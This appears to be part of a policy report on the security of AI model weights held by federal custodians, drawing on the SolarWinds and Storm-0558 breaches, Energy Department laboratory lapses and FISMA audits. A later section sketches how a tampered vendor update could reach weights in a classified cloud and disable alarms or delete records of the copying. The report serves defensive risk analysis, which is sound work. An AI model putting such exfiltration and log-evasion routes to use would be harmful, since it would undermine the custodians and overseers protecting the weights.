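The operation began in September 2019, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds' network and put test code into Orion as a dry run. In February 2020, the hackers started inserting a back door into a file that SolarWinds later included in its updates. SolarWinds didn't notice and released the updates. The release note quoted in WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack* described the update as "bug fixes, increased stability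 and performance improvements". Because the update really did come from SolarWinds, an agency that checked its source would have found nothing wrong.

Nearly 18,000 Orion customers received a tampered update, but the hackers broke further into only a small fraction of those customers. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (February 17, 2021), deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger said the known victims were nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. If all of these victims had received the update, the hackers chose roughly one recipient in 165. The risk would be higher for a custodian of frontier model weights, because the hackers picked high-value targets for espionage and such a custodian would be near the top of their list.

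Neuberger said the hackers had probably compromised any files or emails on a network they entered. They had worked from inside the United States, where the intelligence agencies can see little of what happens on private networks. Several victims were technology companies whose products could be used in further attacks, so she warned that the number of victims might rise.

### How FireEye found the back door

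FireEye, a security company, found the operation because the hackers had also broken into its own network. In late November 2020, it received an alert that someone had registered a second phone for login codes on an employee's account. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye asked the employee, who had not registered one. FireEye's chief executive told Congress that more than 100 staff then worked almost around the clock on the case (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*). He said they had exhausted nearly every other lead on how the hackers got in before they took apart FireEye's copy of the SolarWinds software and found the back door. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and published the technical signs of the intrusion the next day.

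By then, about fifteen months had passed since the hackers broke into SolarWinds, and about ten since they began tampering with its updates. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the breach "was not detected by the multibillion-dollar U.S. government cybersecurity enterprise" (The Washington Times, 2021).

Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023) quotes a Wired report that in late May 2020 the Justice Department noticed a server with a trial version of Orion contacting an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department called in Microsoft and the security firm Mandiant, but nobody recognised the scale of the problem. FireEye, which already owned Mandiant at the time, uncovered the intrusion six months later. This account is less reassuring than Warner's, because it suggests that a custodian can see a supplier's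 software behaving oddly, ask capable experts about it, and still miss the intrusion.

FireEye, GoDaddy and Microsoft triggered a feature in the malware that stopped it from running, but this did not remove hackers who had already moved deeper into a network. In the White House's March 2021 *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials*, an official said that each of the nine agencies had to get an independent review to confirm that the hackers were gone, and that most had finished.

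FireEye also lost some of the tools it used to imitate attackers when testing customers' defences. It released more than 500 countermeasures so that others could detect or block the tools. By February 2021, it had seen no sign that anyone had used the stolen tools.

### The forged keys to government email

When someone signs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user to the mail server. The identity system signs the token with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature instead of requiring the password again. Anyone who has the key can create a valid token for any account the key covers, without a password or a second login check.

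In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used such a key. The main account of the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government. The Board, created in 2022, was a panel of federal officials and private experts who investigated major security incidents.

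Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them altogether after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no system to alert staff that an old key was still active. Tokens signed with the key should not have worked for government mailboxes, but a separate programming flaw made the mail service accept consumer-key tokens for company and government accounts. With the key and the flaw, the group could open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, anywhere in the world.

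The group entered the mailboxes of only 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, around the time Secretary of State Antony Blinken was preparing to visit Beijing. If the average email took up 100 kilobytes, which is a guess, these emails came to six gigabytes, or 0.3 percent of the size of a trillion-weight model. The breach is therefore good evidence that an intruder with a stolen key can get into a well-guarded account, but not that an intruder could remove terabytes without anyone noticing.

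### How the State Department noticed

The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On June 15, 2023, its security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems. The next day, they received several alerts from a rule they had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log of every program that opened a mailbox to flag those that did not normally do so. It had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

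Few other victims could have done the same, because Microsoft supplied the log only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The State Department had bought one, but the Commerce Department had not. Commerce learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later and could not fully reconstruct what the group had done, because Microsoft had never collected the log for Commerce's accounts.

Microsoft dated the first access to mid-May, so the State Department caught the intrusion in about a month, much faster than OPM or the CIA caught theirs. The intrusion may have started earlier, since Microsoft normally kept the relevant records for only 30 days.

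Microsoft probably took far longer to detect the theft of the key itself. It believes the group may have obtained the key after breaking into Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. The hackers had compromised the laptop of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft then gave that engineer access to its own network. If the group took the key in that intrusion, Microsoft did not notice for roughly two years. But Microsoft has no direct evidence linking the intrusion to the theft of the key.

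### What Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key. They ranged from an insider who copied it when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, the company had not settled on one.

In September 2023, Microsoft published what it called the results of its investigation into how the key was stolen. It wrote that a signing system had crashed in April 2021, that the crash dump (a saved copy of what was in memory) had mistakenly included the key, and that staff had moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. The compromised engineer's account could read files there. Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realised that it had not found any dump containing the key. It told the Board in November but did not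 correct the post until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It kept a looser version of the theory as its leading hypothesis.

The Board called the intrusion preventable and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors. It said Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It also cited a second breach, disclosed in January 2024, in which Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service read the email of senior people at Microsoft and gained access to some of the company's source code. GAO had attributed the SolarWinds operation to the same service.

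The Board argued in part that Google, Amazon and Oracle had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, kept a record of many of the tokens it issued, so it could reject a token it had not issued. These comparisons rely largely on what the companies told the Board about themselves, and they had an interest in looking better than a competitor. The Board's conclusions about Microsoft are better supported because Microsoft admitted most of the facts behind them, including that it could not explain the theft.

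In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, written testimony for a House hearing in June 2024, Microsoft's president, Smith (2024), expressed appreciation for the Board's role and wrote that the company accepted responsibility for "each and every one of the issues" in the Board's report (quoted by GeekWire). At the hearing, he deflected some of the criticism and asked the government to impose consequences on state hackers, according to The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024). Microsoft had already begun a security programme in November 2023, and during the intrusion it had cancelled the stolen key, fixed the flaw and replaced its other signing keys. These measures do not rule out a repeat by the same route, because nobody outside the group knows what the route was.

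### Trusting a supplier

In both operations, the hackers bypassed the agencies' own controls by going through a trusted supplier. Agencies that updated Orion promptly, as security staff normally advise, installed the back door. Stronger passwords would not have helped the State Department, because the hackers used a forged token instead of logging in. The department caught them because it could still monitor activity in its own mailboxes.

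Attackers have long targeted suppliers this way. Security companies link Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 theft of RSA's secret keys, which generated login codes for tens of millions of people. In both 2011 and 2023, the group could get into many organisations by stealing from one.

An agency cannot avoid the problem by refusing updates, because old software has known flaws. In October 2026, the FBI blamed a breach of its jobs site on a contractor from Accenture who had not installed a fix for PeopleSoft, a personnel program. *FBI Blames Contractor's Missed Patch for ShinyHunters Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that hackers known as ShinyHunters had obtained personal information about thousands of FBI employees and that the bureau had removed the contractor. Late updates are generally a more common danger than tampered ones,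 so prompt updating remains the better policy for most computers. The choice is harder for a machine that holds model weights and has no internet connection, because outsiders can less easily exploit its old flaws.

### Later intrusions through suppliers' products

Flaws in suppliers' products have let hackers into federal agencies several times since. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing and managing documents, on servers that organisations ran themselves. Researchers first saw large-scale attacks on July 18, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025). The hackers installed a back door that let them read files and run programs on a server without logging in.

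The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies, added the main flaw to its public list of exploited flaws on July 20 and two related ones on July 22 (CISA, *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities*, 2025). An agency that waited for the list would have been at least two days late.

The Energy Department, including its nuclear security agency, and the Department of Homeland Security confirmed that hackers had broken in. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Homeland Security found no evidence that they had taken data. According to SecurityWeek, press counts of the affected agencies ranged from four to more than a dozen. The attack therefore shows how widely one flaw can spread, but little about what the agencies lost.

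Officials disclosed a more telling case in August 2026. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY, which worked through a front company in Nanjing. In September 2024, the group used previously unknown flaws in products from Ivanti, which makes network management and security software, to enter three of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and another health agency. It also entered an American company that makes security devices, and could perhaps have reached that company's customers through it. Over the years, the group exploited products from at least eleven suppliers. On one day in 2024, its scanning system processed more than two million tasks, looking for flaws and trying to exploit them.

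The FBI had been investigating QTFY since at least 2019, but the group remained active until 2026. The public learned of the laboratory intrusions almost two years after they happened. In Kapko's account, officials did not name the three laboratories or say what the hackers took. Only three of the department's seventeen national laboratories are weapons laboratories, and an intrusion into an ordinary office network would not have reached the air-gapped machine at Los Alamos.

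Hackers are still tampering with software before customers receive it. Amazon tied one North Korean group to four compromises of open-source software since 2025 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon uncovers broad North Korean hacking campaign against open-source software*). The finding is not specific to federal systems, but the programs that run AI models usually include many open-source components, so the vendor of a classified AI system may pass on tampered code that it did not write.

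### Did either operation reach classified networks?

No public evidence shows that the SolarWinds hackers or Storm-0558 reached a classified network, but this is weaker than an official finding that they did not.

GAO wrote that Microsoft had told several agencies about breaches of their unclassified systems in the SolarWinds attack. Microsoft could report only the breaches it could see, and it probably had little view of classified systems. Neuberger did not discuss classified networks in her briefing and said the investigation was still at an early stage. The Board described only break-ins to Exchange Online in the Storm-0558 case, and Microsoft's extensive review of its logs found no sign that the group had used the key on other services. The government might also have kept a classified breach secret.

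How the attacks worked is better evidence. The Orion back door had to contact a server on the internet to receive instructions, and defenders disrupted it partly by redirecting that traffic. Staff could have carried a tampered update onto an air-gapped network, but the back door could not have contacted the hackers from there. Similarly, a forged token for an internet email service is useless on a network that the hacker cannot reach. So it is very unlikely that either group remotely controlled a computer on a properly isolated network. It is less certain that no inactive copy of the back door ever got onto one.

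### Updates and keys in a classified cloud

In a classified cloud run by a vendor, which is what OpenAI described in its agreement with the Pentagon, the vendor writes and updates software that runs on the same servers as the weights. Its identity system may also control who has administrator access. Besides the locked building and the separate network, the government therefore has to defend the computers where the vendor builds updates and stores keys, even if they are in an ordinary office with an internet connection.

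A hacker could break into the vendor's development network and add code to an update for the software that runs the model. Staff would then bring the update into the classified environment through a guarded gateway or on physical media. The installed code could read the weights, because the servers have to decrypt them to run the model, but the hacker would still have to get terabytes of data out. A gateway that let through only short, inspected messages would make this very slow, so the hacker would probably need an insider with a drive or a careless transfer by staff. The tampered code could help the insider by switching off the alarms or deleting the record of the copying.

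Microsoft's crash-dump theory shows how a careless transfer might happen, even though the company never found the dump. A server running a large model holds some or all of the weights in memory. If it crashes and saves that memory, the dump could contain the weights, and an engineer might send it to the vendor's office for debugging. Microsoft admitted that its normal debugging process once allowed staff to move crash dumps out of the secure environment. A vendor could prevent this by excluding the weights from crash dumps or by requiring staff to examine dumps inside the classified network.

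A hacker with a stolen key could forge an administrator's token and get powers like those Schulte had at the CIA, without recruiting anyone. The hacker would still have to reach the classified network, so this risk is greatest where the vendor manages the cloud remotely from less protected computers. Most of the controls the Board recommended for cloud companies would apply to a cloud that holds weights.

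| Control the Board recommended | What happened at Microsoft | Effect in a cloud that holds weights |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys for each customer | One key covered all consumer accounts, and a flaw extended it to organisations | A key stolen from the commercial cloud would not work in the classified one |
| A record of every token issued | The mail service accepted tokens that Microsoft had not issued | The system would reject a forged administrator token |
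| Frequent, automatic replacement of keys | A key from 2016 still worked in 2023 | An old stolen key would fail, but a fresh one could still do harm |
| Isolated storage for keys | Microsoft did not protect the key well enough | A break-in at the vendor's office would be less likely to expose keys |
| Logs of all access, including the provider's own, free to customers | Only customers with a premium licence had the log that revealed the intrusion | The agency could see a vendor's administrator read the weights |

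Regularly replacing keys would protect weights less than it protects email. Storm-0558 needed continuing access to read new messages, so monthly key changes would have cut it off, but someone stealing a model needs to copy it only once. Logs that the agency controls would probably help more, provided its staff monitor them as closely as the State Department's staff monitored theirs.

It is unclear how many of these controls the government requires. The Board found that federal rules for cloud services did not consistently require sound handling of keys or tokens. GAO (2021) told Congress that it had made 145 recommendations to 23 agencies about risks from technology suppliers. Classified clouds have stricter rules, and their operators may well keep separate keys inside them. However, public descriptions of the Pentagon's AI agreements, including one with Microsoft, do not cover this.

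Moving the weights to a government-run machine would take away some of the vendor's powers, but the government would still need the vendor's updates. NSPM-11's requirement that the government approve material changes would help against secret changes by the vendor. It would help less against a tampered update that looks routine, because officials would probably approve it, as administrators across the government accepted the tampered Orion update. To catch the tampering, officials would have to test the update on an isolated machine that holds no real weights, and FireEye's experience suggests that finding a well-hidden back door takes rare skills and a reason to look.

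In the SolarWinds operation, one break-in at a supplier led to intrusions at nine agencies. If several agencies hold copies of a model and run the same vendor's software, a single failure could expose every copy, so the agencies' chances of a leak are not independent. The same failure may also expose the developer's own copy, which would somewhat reduce the risk that a government copy adds.

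## The security record of the Department of Energy's laboratories

The Energy Department's laboratories have had documented security lapses from the 1940s to 2025, and outsiders reviewed many of them. This makes them better evidence of whether a custodian improves after a lapse than the breaches at the NSA, the CIA and OPM, which show only how secrets escaped. Los Alamos is also known to run a frontier model on a classified machine. In one of the laboratories' lapses a foreign state certainly got the secrets, while in others staff could not find an item. Only some of the lapses involved classified computers.

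### Spying and the Wen Ho Lee case

The clearest and oldest loss to a foreign state is the design of the plutonium bomb, which Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, worked at Los Alamos during the Second World War. He confessed in 1950, more than four years after passing on the design. The case is weak evidence about the security of model weights stored at Los Alamos today. Fuchs could carry the design in his notes and memory, which nobody could do with model weights, and the Army ran the wartime laboratory, three decades before the Energy Department existed.

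Later suspicions centred on China. President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999), a group of outside advisers, to review security at the weapons laboratories. Its four-member panel, led by former senator Warren Rudman, wrote that the department had "certainly" lost sensitive weapons information to espionage in some cases. It also wrote that most of the cases allowed plausible inferences, but not proof, about where the secrets came from and how they reached other countries. Both statements can be true if the panel knew that a country had the secrets but not who had lost them. The panel also accused leaders in Congress and the administration of exaggeration.

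The best-known suspect was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American physicist at Los Alamos. *Science and Security at Risk*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, recounts that he was accused of giving nuclear secrets to China. In December 1999, prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling classified information, but they never charged him with passing any of it to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count in September 2000. Prosecutors dropped the other counts, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment.

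Lee had nevertheless copied programs and data for simulating nuclear weapons. He moved them from the classified part of the laboratory's computer system to the unclassified part, and then onto portable tapes. Investigators never found some of the tapes, which Lee said he had thrown away. No public evidence shows that anyone else obtained them.

The department had known about this weakness for more than a decade. In 1986, its inspectors warned that any authorised user at one weapons laboratory could secretly declassify a file and move it to the open part of the system. The Rudman panel described the warning but did not name the laboratory.

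Lee's copying of the weapons codes is relevant to model weights, although the failed espionage case is no evidence of a leak to China. Like the NSA's hacking tools, the codes were costly files that another government could have used. Lee's ordinary account let him move them without breaking into anything.

### A culture that resisted security

The Rudman panel blamed the department's culture for its failure to act on such warnings. It said the department had "the worst security record on secrecy" that its members had ever encountered. Officials who disliked a reform could wait for the energy secretary to leave, because the department had had nine in 22 years. Officials had even resisted a presidential directive on security in 1998. One weapons laboratory had given clearances for nuclear weapons data to more than 2,000 employees who did not need classified information, and some people elsewhere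 got clearances so that they could park closer to work.

Culture is hard to measure, and the panel admitted that the people it interviewed did not agree on how to define it. Its better evidence is that reviewers kept finding the same faults over two decades. The panel concluded that the department could not reform itself and recommended moving the weapons work to a more independent agency. In 2000, the government established the NNSA to take over this work.

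In spring 2000, Los Alamos lost track of two hard drives containing nuclear weapons information for an emergency team that disables terrorist or stolen bombs. Baker and Hamilton (2000) reviewed the incident for the president in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*. The laboratory's director learned on June 1 that the drives had been missing for at least 24 days. On June 16, they turned up behind a photocopier, inside the secure area but outside the vault where they belonged.

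Investigators had repeatedly searched the room before the drives were found there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*. An official told the newspaper that somebody had probably left the drives there because they were afraid to come forward. This would explain why earlier searches failed, but Baker and Hamilton found no proof of where the drives had been or whether anyone had copied them. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said there was no evidence of espionage and announced that the department would encrypt classified drives, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000). The incident therefore shows that the laboratory lost control of secrets, but not that they leaked.

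In 2004, an inventory at Los Alamos showed that two classified disks were missing, and the director halted work across the laboratory. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that staff had only created labels for them. Counting every missing item as a leak would therefore exaggerate the risk, though a laboratory with such poor records would struggle to notice a real theft.

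### The laboratories' reply

Scientists at the laboratories argued that strict security could damage the work it was meant to protect. Baker and Hamilton largely agreed. They wrote that science needs open access to information and free debate, while secrecy requires dividing information up and limiting who sees it. In their view, the laboratories had generally managed this tension well for decades, with a few dramatic exceptions. They said that perfect security would be useless if a laboratory could no longer produce anything worth protecting.

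In a passage quoted by AIP, they found that the Lee affair, the search for the drives and a recent fire had together "devastated morale and productivity". The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) reported that more people were turning down jobs at Los Alamos and that there was "a real exodus" from its main computer-science group. The newspaper attributed the exodus to better pay in the private sector, so it is unclear how much the security crackdown contributed. Losing such people could weaken security, because a laboratory needs skilled staff to run its classified computers safely.

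The strongest part of the reply is about reporting mistakes. Baker and Hamilton recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy on information security so that employees could report incidents without fearing undue punishment. Early reporting would matter a great deal for model weights, because it might let a laboratory recover a misplaced drive before anyone copied it.

The argument for openness is weaker where a control doesn't affect the science. The Rudman panel pointed out that NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had done advanced research while keeping "a respectable record of security". Locking a computer cabinet doesn't stop scientists from debating ideas or working with foreign colleagues on unclassified subjects. Los Alamos failed to take such simple precautions before its next major lapse.

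### Classified files in a trailer

On July 27, 2006, Jessica Quintana, who worked for a subcontractor scanning old documents in a Los Alamos vault, took classified files home in a backpack. She had printed some of them and copied others to a thumb drive, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information* (2007). Local police found the drive 82 days later. They had come to Quintana's trailer because neighbours reported a fight, and searched it after arresting a man hiding inside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Breach at lab called significant*.

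Investigators also found more than 200 printed documents. The newspaper cited a summary that put the number of documents on thumb drives at 408, but it could not verify that figure. Quintana pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and admitted in her plea to keeping the files at home. Prosecutors did not say that she had passed them to anyone, but other people had been in the trailer, and an electronic file could have been copied without leaving a trace on the drive.

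The inspector general's inquiry into the vault is some of the best public evidence about classified computing at Los Alamos. Friedman told Congress in *Statement of Gregory H. Friedman* (2007) that after the Lee case the energy secretary had ordered the laboratories to make it physically impossible to move classified data to unclassified devices. The department never put the order into its computer security policy, and Los Alamos left many USB ports working. Laboratory officials acknowledged in emails in the spring of 2006 that anyone could easily plug in a device and copy files, but they did not fix the problem across the laboratory.

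Los Alamos had also bought locks for its computer cabinets after an earlier scare over missing drives, but managers then decided that cabinets inside vaults could stay unlocked if they contained no removable media. One manager conceded that using the locks could have prevented the copying.

The same person served as the vault's system administrator and its security officer, and so approved their own actions. Laboratory officials told Friedman that this problem existed in classified computing sites across Los Alamos. The laboratory had more than 2,700 separate classified computing operations. The federal office overseeing it had the equivalent of one and a half employees for classified security and did not physically inspect the systems. Headquarters inspectors normally came every two years, but had not inspected the classified systems for about four years.

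The 2006 case shows that the laboratory had learned little from the previous ones. An energy secretary had identified the right remedy seven years earlier, and the laboratory had already bought some of the equipment. Friedman said that nobody might ever have learned of the removal if police had not discovered it by accident.

This time the department imposed larger penalties, fining the former and current operators of Los Alamos a total of $3.3 million, according to SC Magazine's *Energy Department hits university with fine over Los Alamos breach*. The Department of Energy's *Compliance Order, Los Alamos National Security, LLC* (2007) also required the new operator to correct long-standing failings. GAO's *Nuclear Security*, testimony from 2008, said physical security at Los Alamos was "in a period of significant improvement", with more than two dozen initiatives under way. No comparable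 removal of classified computer files from the laboratory seems to have become public since. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the laboratory did not detect the 2006 removal and could have missed others.

### Intrusions into office networks

Remote hackers have repeatedly entered the department's ordinary networks. In 2011, hackers broke into two science laboratories, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Pacific Northwest in Washington state. Both disconnected from the internet while they dealt with the intrusions, and neither reported losing classified data. In 2024, Chinese hackers entered the networks of three of the department's laboratories through flaws in Ivanti's products.

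The SharePoint attacks of July 2025 reached the NNSA. The Energy Department's press secretary, Ben Dietderich, said the attacks began affecting the department on July 18 and compromised only a small number of systems. Cyber Daily reported that he attributed the limited impact to the department's use of Microsoft's cloud, since the flaw affected servers that organisations ran themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cited an unnamed person who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised.

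These statements came within days of the discovery, before the department could have completed a thorough investigation. Microsoft said that three Chinese groups had been exploiting the flaws since as early as July 7 (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*). OPM's first account of its breach greatly understated the loss. Still, there is no public evidence that the SharePoint hackers reached a classified network, and an air gap would have made that very difficult.

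Office networks can hold material that would help someone steal weights. GAO's *Information Security* (2008) noted that even the unclassified network at Los Alamos contained sensitive information. An intruder on such a network might learn who administers the AI system, how staff deliver updates or when a contractor will replace a drive.

### The unfinished insider-threat programme

In 2014, the department set up a programme to detect and stop dishonest or careless insiders, after a presidential order that followed an Army analyst's leak. More than eight years later, the department had not met seven of the 26 minimum standards for such programmes, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023). Outside reviewers had made about 50 findings and recommendations, but the department did not formally track what it did about them. NASA, which the department had paid for technical help, ended its review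 early because the department had made so little progress.

Some of the unmet standards concerned training and annual reports, which have only an indirect effect on theft. The most relevant standard required the department to be able to monitor user activity on all its classified networks. Officials told GAO that the department could not monitor all of them. They also had not identified how many stand-alone classified networks it had, so they did not know how large the gap was.

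Isolating a network from outside connections does little to stop an insider, as the Trenchant case also showed. Schulte at the CIA and Quintana at Los Alamos both took files from networks that nobody was monitoring properly. An administrator could open a model file stored on such a network without anyone noticing for months.

The security office and the counterintelligence office split responsibility for the programme and reported separately to the energy secretary. The budget also had no dedicated money for the contractors who run the weapons sites. In 2017, the last year for which the programme had published figures, the department recorded about 250 unclassified insider incidents and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were unintentional, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system. This suggests a careless transfer of weights is a realistic danger, though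 few of these incidents would have involved terabytes of data.

The department agreed with GAO's recommendations. By April 2025, it had revised its insider-threat order, according to GAO (2025). The revision may have closed some of the gaps in written policy, but it does not show that the department now monitors every classified network.

### The newest audits

The inspector general has continued to find basic faults in unclassified systems. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) covered tests at 29 locations in the 2024 fiscal year. The department had closed 19 of 63 earlier recommendations, while auditors issued 79 new ones. At one location, 58 of the 62 workstations tested had serious flaws because they ran software its maker no longer supported. Another location was missing patches on 10 of 15 servers tested in 2023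 and, after auditors had reported the problem, on 17 of 18 tested a year later.

Some sites did better. Auditors checked the system inventories at six sites and found four accurate. The published version doesn't name the sites, so outsiders cannot tell how Los Alamos performed. A follow-up letter, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), reported 33 findings for fiscal year 2025, 13 of them repeats.

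More than 25 years after the Rudman panel, auditors still describe some of the resistance it found. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) reported that some sites followed their local federal office but not the department's chief information officer. Site officials objected to instructions that came without funding, and many contractors still assessed their security against outdated requirements. A lack of money is more excusable than arrogance, but it still leaves the sites without the controls. The department also lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, which may have left fewer people to supervise the contractors.

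*The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (DOE Office of Inspector General, May 2026) reported that the department had not completed a comprehensive inventory of its information systems. The accounting firm KPMG did the audit, and the department accepted all 11 of its recommendations. An individual laboratory may well have a better list than headquarters, but if the department does not know all its systems, it cannot easily check which of them hold a copy of a model.

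### What is known about the classified side

Each documented lapse in protecting classified material involved someone with authorised access or an item that went missing inside a secure area. The known remote intrusions affected office networks.

| Case | What is established | Where the material or intrusion was |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs, 1940s | The Soviet Union received the secrets | Documents and his own knowledge |
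| Wen Ho Lee, 1990s | He copied files and took them out; nobody has shown that others got them | Classified computing system |
| Hard drives, 2000 | They were missing for weeks; nobody has shown that they were copied | Portable drives from a vault |
| Jessica Quintana, 2006 | She took files home; nobody has shown that she passed them on | Classified computers in a vault |
| Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, 2011 | Hackers got in; neither laboratory reported a classified loss | Office networks |
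| SharePoint, 2025 | Hackers got in; no classified loss is known | Office servers |

This pattern supports the view that classified networks are better protected against outsiders. The Rudman panel, despite its harsh verdict, praised the laboratories' fences, guards and sensors, and it found only a few cases in which an outsider had broken through them. But Quintana's case and the gaps in monitoring that GAO described in 2023 suggest that the laboratories have not controlled insiders well.

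Most of the evidence that could settle the matter is secret. The inspector general's regular cybersecurity evaluations cover only unclassified systems. The full governance audit of May 2026 is not public, because it contains controlled information. The Department of Energy has its own independent assessors, but its *Fiscal Year 2025 Year End Report* links only to their unclassified reports. A national task force assessed the department's insider-threat programme several times between 2016 and 2020. Those assessments are classified, although GAO could use an unclassified summary from 2022.

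Secrecy makes sense here, since a public list of unpatched classified machines would help a thief. But it also means the lack of recent public criticism is almost no evidence that the classified systems are secure, because the public would see the same thing whether auditors had found excellent controls or serious failings.

Venado may be safer than the vault Quintana worked in. It is one large, well-known machine, so the department is unlikely to have left it off an inventory, and Los Alamos has had nearly two decades to fix its ports and cabinets. When staff handle nuclear explosives, the department requires authorised people to keep each other or the item in full view. The laboratory could apply a similar rule to anyone who opens the file of weights, but it has not disclosed whether it does.

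## What auditors found in federal agencies

The Energy Department's audits are part of a government-wide system. An inspector general or outside auditor reviews each agency's computer security every year, and GAO carries out broader reviews for Congress. The results allow a rough comparison of agencies, but auditors publish far less about the classified systems where agencies are most likely to run frontier models.

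### How the yearly reviews work

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires auditors to test a representative sample of an agency's systems and judge whether its security programme is effective. A 2002 law had required them to judge only whether the agency complied with the rules. Auditors mostly answered yes-or-no questions under that law, such as whether staff had received security training, according to the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024) from CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general.

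The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) now writes the questions with the inspectors general. The 25 questions in 2025 covered topics such as how complete an agency's list of its systems is and how well the agency monitors its equipment. Auditors grade each answer on the five levels defined in CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025). The table shows how the levels would apply to a rule about who may copy a file of model weights.

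| Level | What it would mean for the rule |
|---|---|
| 1. Ad hoc | Nobody has written a rule, and staff decide each time |
| 2. Defined | A written rule exists, but staff do not follow it consistently |
| 3. Consistently implemented | Staff follow the rule, but nobody measures whether it works |
| 4. Managed and measurable | The agency measures whether the rule works and changes it if necessary |
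| 5. Optimized | The rule is routine across the agency, which keeps updating it as threats change |

OMB counts Level 4 as effective, so an agency whose staff reliably follow sensible rules can still be rated ineffective. Auditors average the grades but can use their judgment, and may call a programme effective below Level 4. In CIGIE's example, a small agency with simple systems might decide that a higher level is not worth the cost, while a large intelligence agency might accept nothing below Level 5.

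GAO usually compares many agencies on one subject in its reviews. It also keeps a High-Risk List of government activities that are badly managed or especially open to fraud and waste, with 38 areas as of February 2025. Information security has been on the list since 1997, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* overview. GAO widened the entry in 2003 and 2015 to include critical infrastructure and personal privacy, so the entry's long time on the list is weak evidence that any particular agency has failed to improve.

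### The ratings and their trend

Inspectors general judged security programmes ineffective at 15 of the 23 large civilian agencies in fiscal year 2022, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024). FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’* put the number at 18 for fiscal year 2021.

CIGIE's figures look much better than GAO's, with about 60 percent of agencies rated effective each year from 2020 to 2023. Most of the difference comes from some 60 small agencies that GAO left out. If 60 percent of all 84 agencies were rated effective in 2022, then about 42 of the small ones were, or 70 percent, compared with a third of the large ones. The large agencies are a better guide to the risk for model weights, since small agencies are unlikely to receive them.

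The improvement from 2021 to 2022 may not be real, because the number of questions fell from 57 to 20 in the same year. CIGIE matched the questions as closely as it could and found that average grades rose between 2020 and 2023 in every area except "identify", which includes knowing what equipment and suppliers an agency has. This suggests modest progress, but too little for more agencies to pass. Agencies did best on training and responding to incidents, and worst on managing risks from suppliers, on whom anyone holding model weights would also depend.

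Neither GAO nor CIGIE seems to have published a government-wide share for a later year, but reviews of single agencies are available. In 2025, auditors rated the health department ineffective for the sixth year in a row, according to the department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). OPM OIG (2025) rated the personnel agency at Level 2, ten years after the agency discovered the theft of its investigation files. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration fell short in nine of ten areas. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that it was rated effective.

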